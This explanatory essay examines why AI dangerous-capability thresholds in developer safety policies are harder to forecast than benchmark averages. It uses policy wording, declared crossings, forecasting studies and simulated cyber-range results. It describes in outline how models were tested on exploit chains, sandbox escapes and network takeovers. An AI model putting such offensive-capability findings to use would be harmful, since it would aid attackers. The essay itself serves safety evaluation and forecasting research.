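# Why dangerous-capability thresholds are harder to forecast than benchmark averages

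## Benchmark averages, capability thresholds and the argument in outline

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the results. Researchers run an AI model on every item, grade each attempt and take the mean, which is the benchmark average. If the model would solve item *i* with probability p_i, the average over *n* items estimates (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n)/n. It measures the model's success only on those items. Benchmarks cover many subjects, including school mathematics, programming, medicine and skills that could do harm. A common kind in computer security is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's model GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI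 models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Unlike a score on such a test, a capability threshold has a consequence in itself. It is a level of hazardous ability, written into a safety policy, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that AI companies began writing these policies voluntarily and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. Safeguards take time to build and test, so a developer would like to know well ahead when its models will reach a threshold. That requires a forecast, meaning a statement about the future that people can later check, preferably with a probability attached.

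### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, covers Google DeepMind's models. The table gives one threshold from each company for each kind of hazard, where there is one. In the cyber row, a zero-day exploit is a working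 attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy weapons of catastrophic potential | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale |
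| Cyber attack | Critical: zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | No cyber threshold | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" plausibly due to automation | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of AI in its development |

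Most of these are words of degree (meaningful, significantly, many, sufficient), and none of the biology or cyber entries contains a number that a test could return. The biology entries concern uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it, so they need a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. The AI research row does contain numbers, but a doubled rate of progress is relative to what would have happened if AI had contributed little, which nobody can observe directly.

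Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, saying it "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in between rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Someone who made a forecast about one of these thresholds two years earlier might now have trouble saying what would make it correct.

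### How a developer declares a crossing

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that the company has fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. Passing a threshold does not establish that the model has reached that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability, before it makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompts and tools keep appearing.

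Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability level, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Performance on general benchmarks helps Google decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, but the assessment itself relies on other tests and experts.

Anthropic has moved furthest from using a fixed pass mark. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Anthropic thus came close to admitting that it could not make such a forecast, though it had good reason to want one. In 2026 it wrote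 that it could not give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The date on which a developer treats a threshold as crossed depends partly on the burden of proof. A developer that must show a dangerous ability is absent will act as soon as it can't, which is earlier than if it waited for evidence that the ability is present. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in May 2025, required evidence of absence. A model could stay under the ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2 (for AI Safety Level), only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it could no longer show this for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the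 threshold. The date therefore depended on the state of Anthropic's tests as well as the model's ability, and a more precise test might have cleared Opus 4 and delayed the activation until a later model.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra went through both stages in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and on expert assessments. Its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first at that level.

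The evidence for the September finding included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known vulnerabilities. A perfect score separates a model from its predecessors but doesn't show how far its ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training. So it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox, the isolated environment in which web pages run, and executed commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it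 combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI did not name a deciding score. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests in the announcement cover one browser and one operating system, so someone had to judge that success on these would carry over to others. That judgement looks reasonable, but a different committee might have made it in July or in October. Thresholds for AI research also depend on judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared its own met in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models.

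These crossings were partly surprises. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any model reached a Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, after the first Astra announcement, and the September finding rested on the 2025 wording. OpenAI did better over shorter periods. It warned about biology in June 2025 and gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating in July. In December 2025, Axios reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and the first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. Such warnings are useful but give no date, since a careful organisation issues them when it thinks a crossing is near but cannot say how near.

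### Two forecasting questions

People who forecast AI progress ask two questions that are easy to confuse: how well will a model do at a given date, and when will models reach a given level? Let S(t) be the best score at time t, L the level of interest and T the date on which models reach it. If the best score never falls, the chance that T is no later than t equals the chance that S(t) is at least L. Someone who knows L and has a good forecast of the score over time can therefore work out when models are likely to reach L.

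An error of e points in the score shifts the date by roughly e divided by the slope of the curve. Between August and November 2025, the capture-the-flag score rose by 49 points, or about 16 a month. This is only an illustration, since two models are too few to establish a trend. At that pace, an error of 10 points shifts the date by less than three weeks. On a benchmark that gains one point a month, the same error shifts it by ten months. Near the top of the scale, the curve flattens and the date can't be read from it.

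Forecasts of a capability threshold are also subject to error in L itself. Suppose experts agree that a benchmark is relevant to the Critical cyber level but cannot say whether the level corresponds to a score of 60 or 95. Even a perfect forecast of the score then leaves a window of 35 points, which takes about two months to cross at the faster pace and nearly three years at the slower one. Forecasters also get less practice with thresholds, because each company crosses a given threshold only once, whereas they can check a prediction of a benchmark average against every new model.

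### The argument in five steps

This would matter little if some measurable quantity rose steadily towards each threshold and had a known value there. The structural argument is that no quantity does both, because of the nature of the hazardous abilities and the way people test for them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Hazardous abilities need many subskills at once.** OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from ideation to release, and a model that helps with four of them may leave a novice stuck at the fifth. This premise would fail if one subskill turned out to be the bottleneck, so that progress on it alone predicted success at the whole task. It would also lose most of its force if the subskills rose so closely together that one number could stand for them all.

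2. **Evaluators measure these abilities with few items.** Realistic tests are expensive to build and some are dangerous to run; OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench had 20 items. Against this, someone could produce a test with hundreds of independent items at the difficulty of the threshold, or show that a small set already gives estimates precise enough to plan by. Repeating the same few items many times would not do, since many runs of one item are still one item.

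3. **Graders score the items pass or fail.** An exploit gives control of the machine or it does not, and an attempt that stops just short gets the same zero as one that never began. The premise is false wherever graders award partial credit. It is harmless if partial credit, or the success rate over repeated runs, climbs visibly before the first reliable success and gives fair warning of it.

4. **What matters is the best performance, not the typical one.** An attacker can try many times and keep the attempt that works, and can put more effort into prompts and tools than the evaluator did. OpenAI accordingly aims its tests at the high end of what such people could draw out of a model. Two findings would count against the premise: a stable gap between best and typical performance, which would let forecasters track the typical and add a constant, or evidence that real attacks demand reliability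 because a failed attempt gives the attacker away.

5. **So no smooth, well-measured quantity leads to the date of crossing.** The plainest refutation would be a record of success. If forecasters had picked a quantity before a crossing, extrapolated it and come within a few months of the right date, and had done so for more than one hazard, the conclusion would be wrong whatever the merits of the premises.

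Thresholds may instead be hard to forecast simply because their wording is loose and a committee decides whether they have been crossed. This rival explanation doesn't depend on any of the first four steps. If it is right, an ability with a single subskill, tested on thousands of items with generous partial credit, would be just as hard to forecast if the policy's threshold were a "meaningful" amount of it. The Astra and ASL-3 decisions fit this explanation about as well as the structural one. Hazardous tasks with a mechanical criterion of success, such as taking over a simulated company network from start to finish, can help to distinguish the two. If models also begin to complete those tasks at unforeseen times, loose wording cannot be the whole cause.

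## Why averages over many items can be extrapolated, and how well

The structural argument contrasts capability thresholds with benchmark averages, so it depends on the averages being predictable. They are predictable up to a point, partly for an arithmetic reason that would hold for any test with enough varied items.

### Single items jump while the mean climbs

Researchers in educational testing developed a simple model of exam questions that carries over to AI. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each item *i* has a difficulty b_i on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the item is

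p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b_i)))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 95% when ability is three units higher, and 5% when it is three units lower. The expected benchmark average is the mean of p_i over all the items.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items whose difficulties are evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and five successive AI models take it, each three units more able than the last. The table shows each model's chance of answering three of the items correctly, along with its average chance over all 1,000.

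| Ability θ | Item with b = −4 | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 4 | Average over 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| −3 | 73% | 5% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | over 99% | 95% | 27% | 65% |
| 6 | over 99% | over 99% | 88% | 80% |

The average gains 15 points at every step, and a straight line through the first three values would have predicted the last two. The item with difficulty 4 barely changes across the first three models, then rises from 2% to 88% in two steps. Every item jumps like this, but at a different time, so the average rises steadily. Even the average eventually levels off, since two more steps of the same size would take it only to 93% and 99%.

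All of this depends on the items varying in difficulty. If all 1,000 items had difficulty 4, the average would match the column for that one item exactly and jump as abruptly as the score on a single question.

Averaging also cancels errors. Real models do better or worse on particular items than their ability would suggest, perhaps because the training data included a similar problem or because the question was worded confusingly. Suppose these deviations are typically 30 points per item. If they are independent, their effect on the average is 30/√n, which is about one point for 1,000 items. But if each pair of deviations has a correlation of ρ, the effect is 30 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). A correlation of only 0.1 then leaves an error of 9.5 points for 1,000 items, and adding more items hardly reduces it. Correlations like this can easily arise, because a new training method that helps with one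 algebra problem will probably help with others. An average over many different kinds of test should therefore be easier to predict than an average over one kind, however many items it includes.

### Many tests against one

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found this pattern in models that are tiny by today's standards. They trained 104 language models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on three different collections of text. They then tried to predict the results of the largest models from those of smaller ones, in two steps. First, a scaling law (a formula fitted to the smaller models) gave the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, from the amount of computation and the ratio of training text to model size. A second formula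 turned the loss L into an average error rate over 17 tests:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants that they estimated from the data. The fit used a twentieth of the computation that the largest model needed.

For the average over the 17 tests, the predicted error rate differed from the true one by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of its value, depending on the training text. For four individual tests, the differences ranged from about 2% to 82%. The largest was for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag has thousands of questions, so a shortage of items can't explain the difference, but the questions are all of one kind and their errors are correlated.

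The 0.05% error makes the prediction look more reliable than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error on the same prediction rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one small model scored ten points or more above chance. This filter is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, and they report that adding tests near chance did not overturn the result. But it removes tasks at which every current model fails, and people who worry about a hazardous ability often want to know about those tasks.

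### A forecast from February 2025

Developers keep changing how they train their leading models and seldom publish the details, so forecasters outside the companies have less information to work with. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, each based on either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predicted the score directly, using a logistic curve. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of general capability, which the researchers assumed to rise in a straight line, and then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the first principal component of many benchmark results, roughly the weighted sum that best captures how models differ, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

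Pimpale and colleagues tested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each route to the older models and predicting the best of the newer ones. Going from date to principal component to score had the smallest typical error, at 8.2 points. Going through the Elo rating came second at 9.5, and going directly from date to score gave 12.5. They chose the Elo route anyway, because nearly every leading model had a rating. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the results gave little evidence of how the method would do over a year.

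They then made real forecasts, for January 2026, on three benchmarks of models working as agents. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, with scores scaled so that 1 matches a human expert. For the first two, they made one forecast for models with simple tools and little elicitation (work to get the best performance out of a model), and another for models with the best public set-ups. Scores could differ widely between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their own simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

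Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forecast, little elicitation | Forecast, best set-ups | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
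| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores come from well-elicited models, so they should be compared with the forecasts for the best set-ups. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, but this comparison is rougher because the forecast was based on lightly elicited models and the final score covered only five of the seven problems. Assuming no change from the scores listed in the survey would have produced errors of 26 points, 47 points and 0.53, respectively. Extrapolation therefore removed about three quarters of the error on SWE-Bench Verified, two thirds on Cybench and a quarter on RE-Bench.

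The forecast errors grew as the number of items fell from 500 to 40 to seven, as the arithmetic of averaging would suggest, but three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their fit might be too conservative because it relied mostly on models from before the arrival of reasoning models, which use much more computation while answering. A change of that sort raises performance on many items at once, so more items would probably not have prevented the two underestimates.

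For SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, nearly everyone's forecasts were too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. One possible cause is that the highest achievable score is below 100%, the level at which Pimpale and colleagues' logistic curve flattened out. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the items are faulty, and found that all the models it had run could, between them, solve only 87%. It doubts that faulty items explain a score as low as 81%, and suggests that chance may have played a part.

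Forecast errors look different when measured in time rather than in score. The Cybench forecast was 66% for January 2026 and 90% for around December 2026. The logistic curve between those points reaches 82%, the actual score, in about July, so that score came at least six months early. The central forecast for reaching expert level on RE-Bench was also around December 2026, but a model passed that level before the end of 2025. That date fell within the 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was too wide to be much use to a developer for planning.

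The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025, which allows a small comparison between forecasts of averages and forecasts of thresholds. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. One event that respondents thought less likely than not is weak evidence, but Epoch AI thinks they clearly underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

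### Where the fitted trends break down

If averages over one kind of test are as unreliable as HellaSwag suggests, a simple formula should fail to fit most individual benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked each of the 46 tests from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17 for a smooth trend, meaning a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. They found one in 18 tests, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden climb. They call the last pattern breakthrough scaling. The item model produces this simple shape when a benchmark's items have similar difficulties, but someone who sees only the flat part cannot tell when the climb will begin.

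Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. On a test of common sense, the trend was irregular in Gadre and colleagues' data but clean in data from another group, whose experiment differed in details including the number of answer choices.

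These results are consistent with the successful prediction of the 17-test average, because that average covered different tests. They are evidence against assuming that a single benchmark is predictable because it has many questions. A different method might still predict the 61% of tests outside the 39% figure.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on 9,504 curves of accuracy during training, then showed it the first fifth of a new run and had it predict the rest. Its average error over 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws fitted separately to each test, even though the logistic laws were given the true future loss. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the logistic law was off by 3.6 points, while guessing the average accuracy from earlier runs was off by 3.9. The logistic laws' errors were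 about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The neural network did better there too, but it needs to see some of the accuracy curve first, and a curve that has stayed at zero gives it little information.

Researchers can also look for stability in the scores of the best models instead of typical ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for several thousand openly available models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve, as a function of training compute, below which 98% of models should fall. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points,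 compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it is good evidence that the curve stays stable for a few months but little evidence of how far it extends to larger models.

For difficult mathematics, the relation between model size and score changed over time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest models in their data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who had extrapolated from model size alone would have missed nearly the whole rise in the mathematics score, even though that score is an average over many problems. Averaging did not prevent this error because better training methods improved the answers to most of the problems together.

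The loss is the smoothest quantity available because it averages over an enormous number of small predictions. Even so, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found two obstacles to extrapolating it from small models. The first is trying too few combinations of training settings. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they found no scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. The second is variation between samples. When they repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out.

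Ordinary regression shows why. If a straight line is fitted to *n* points at positions x_j with mean x̄, and each point carries an error of typical size s, the typical error of the line at a new position x is

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_j − x̄)²)

If a line is fitted to four model sizes, each double the last, its error is 0.84s at the largest size, 2.1s three doublings further on, and 3.8s after seven, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement. These figures assume that a line is the correct form. A scaling law also includes a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, which is hard to estimate from small models. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two designs for a language model. One design won at large scale if they estimated a separate floor for each, and the other won if they assumed a common floor. They could still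 draw useful conclusions about which design was better near the data. They had no reliable law for performance on downstream tasks, and they note that changing the training data also breaks the link between loss and ability.

### How much averaging buys

The item model gives a rough idea of how large the advantage is. In the example with 1,000 items, the average rises by five points per unit of ability, so a 16-point miss, like the one on Cybench, would mean the forecaster had misjudged ability by 3.2 units. For a single item whose difficulty lies halfway between the forecast ability and the true one, the same mistake is the difference between a 17% and an 83% chance of success, an error of 66 points. The forecaster misjudges ability by the same amount in both cases, but the average changes more slowly with ability, so its error is about a quarter as large.

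Averages lose much of their advantage over single items when the goal is to predict a date. If ability grows faster than expected, the average reaches 80% early and the single item becomes solvable early, by about the same number of months. The average still has the advantage that a forecaster knows the current score and the score to wait for. If every model has failed an item, the forecaster knows only that its difficulty is well above current ability.

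Averages are therefore easier to forecast than single hard tasks. The advantage is clear when the training method stays the same and the tests are varied, but much smaller when the method changes. Forecasts of a broad benchmark score a year ahead seem likely to be off by 5 to 15 points, and by more when a new kind of model arrives. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how long preparations take. A developer that needed a year to prepare for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, and that trusted the central forecast of December 2026, would have started preparing at about the time a model had already passed that level.

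## Cyber attacks as chains of steps

Someone attacking a computer network usually has to complete a series of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, and gains little from completing only some of them. This is a clear example of the structural argument's first premise. Cyber offence is well suited to testing that premise because researchers can build a network, divide the attack into steps and count how many a model completes.

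### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack is a chain of *n* steps. The model completes each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole chain is then

P = p^n

The table applies this to a 32-step chain. Its last column gives the chain length the model would complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success at each step | Success at 32 steps | Length completed half the time |
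|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% looks negligible on a benchmark of single steps, but it halves the failure rate and so doubles the length of the chain a model can complete.

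The same arithmetic magnifies errors in estimating *p*. For small errors, the relative error in P is about *n* times the relative error in *p*. With 32 steps, an estimate of *p* that is 1% too high makes P 37% too high, and one that is 1% too low makes P 28% too low. If the true success rate per step is 95% and an evaluator estimates it at just under 96%, the evaluator will predict a 27% chance of finishing the chain when the true chance is 19%.

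### Bottlenecks, shared causes and retries

Real attacks break all of these assumptions. Independence causes the least trouble, because the chance of finishing is always the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the model has completed the earlier ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models a cyber attack this way. Independence matters when someone measures the steps separately, each from a fresh start, and then multiplies the results.

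The steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 31 of the 32 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and the last one succeeds with probability *b*. The chance of finishing, P, is then about 0.97 × *b*, so a 1% error in *b* is no longer magnified and produces only a 1% error in P. The chain is then as hard to forecast as its hardest step. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends combining data on past attacks with expert interviews to find such bottlenecks, which it defines as stages that present significant hurdles to the attacker. A bottleneck makes forecasting easier, but success at a single step can still jump as abruptly as success on a single test item.

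Steps can also succeed or fail together because of a shared cause, such as a correct or mistaken reading of the network. Suppose that the AI model has a 99% chance of success at each step in half of the runs and a 91% chance in the other half. The average is 95%, for which the simple formula gives a 19% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 39%, nearly all of it from the good runs. If the steps were perfectly correlated, it would be 95%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) deals with part of this problem by grouping steps that use the same tactic. Experts then estimate one joint probability for all the uses of that tactic in an attack, and the risk model leaves out tactics that the attack doesn't need. This leaves fewer probabilities to multiply, so the chance of finishing rises less steeply as they increase.

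Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of finishing. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Later accuracy fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, so mistakes led to more mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, which under the formula implies about a fifth as many errors per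 step.

Retries change the result most. A model with a 70% chance of passing each step would finish 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. If it can try each step up to three times, its chance of passing a step rises to 97.3% (1 − 0.3³), and its chance of finishing rises to 42%.

That figure assumes that each try is independent of the last. Tries were not independent in tests by METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In the extreme case, a model averages 70% because it always passes 70% of the steps and always fails the rest, so retrying does not help. To benefit from retrying, the model must also notice that it has failed. In *How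 Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), repeated answers to a test of expert knowledge raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they did not.

Defenders make retries risky. If each failed try carries a 10% risk that someone notices and shuts the attacker out, the attacker's chance of finishing falls from 42% to 14%. At a 20% risk, it falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a success rate on an undefended network is a poor guide to the rate on a defended one.

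### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated computer network for practising attacks, known as a cyber range. The attack it simulates, "The Last Ones", comes close to the textbook chain. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, in each run.

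In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model, saved after more training, finished six of ten.

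The chain model makes a prediction that these results can test. If a run ends at its first failed step, the average number of completed steps is

p + p² + ... + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

An average of 16 steps therefore implies a *p* of about 0.953, and an average of 22 implies about 0.976. Raising each *p* to the 32nd power gives that model's expected completion rate. The table also includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI tested with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published the results in July.

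| Model | Average steps completed | Completion rate implied by a pure chain | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

All three models finished less often than the pure chain implies, and the same seems to hold for stronger models. CAISI gives an average of 28.5 steps for the most cyber-capable American models, which implies a completion rate of about 80%, but the two best results were six and seven out of ten.

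Bad luck could explain any one of these gaps, but it is a poorer explanation of all three together. If the averages are exact, a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, and the results for Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview each had about a one in four chance of occurring. Across all three, the pure chain implies about nine finished runs out of 30, and chance would produce four or fewer only about 2% of the time.

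Unequal steps explain the pattern better. Mythos Preview's average of 22 includes three runs that reached step 32, so the seven runs that failed must have averaged about 18 steps. In a pure chain with the same overall average, the failed runs would have ended earlier, at about 13 steps on average. The failed runs of Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 also got three or four steps further than the formula predicts. Runs would fail late like this if the early steps were easy and something in the middle was hard. For example, a model that always completed the first 18 steps, had a 30% chance at the 19th and then always completed the rest would average 22.2 steps and finish three runs in ten, almost exactly matching Mythos Preview. Other patterns would fit too, but this one needs only one uncertain step.

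AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar stall in the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI cautions that such a result can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long operation.

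The token limit could also produce late failures. A run on the range does not really end at the first failed step, because the model can try again until its tokens run out. If most runs advance at a similar pace, an average of 16 steps means that nearly all of them were about halfway through when they ended, and possibly none was close to finishing. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint's average had levelled off within the limit, high but still short of 32 steps, so more tokens alone would probably have helped little in the runs it did not finish.

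Branching routes could raise or lower the result. Completing a step on a side branch would raise the average without moving the model closer to the end, while an alternative route would let the model finish without passing every obstacle. AISI describes its ranges as sequential chains, and CAISI notes that "The Last Ones" has an intended path, so side branches are probably not the main reason for the shortfall.

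Assuming a uniform chain leads to a very different forecast from assuming a chain with a bottleneck. A forecaster who saw Opus 4.6 complete 16 steps in February 2026 and assumed a uniform chain would have expected about one run in five to finish already. One who suspected a bottleneck would have expected none to finish, but could not have predicted from the step count when a model would get past it. Two months later a model did, and the completion rate rose from zero to 30% while the average number of steps rose by six.

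### A short chain that was harder

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete it and got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office computing rather than industrial equipment. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If its steps had been as easy as those of "The Last Ones", a longer range, the later checkpoint should have finished about 89% of its attempts, but it finished three of ten. If all seven steps were equally hard, that implies a success rate of 84% per step, compared with 98.4% on "The Last Ones". Ten attempts on each range are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the gap between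 89% and 30% is much too large to be due to chance.

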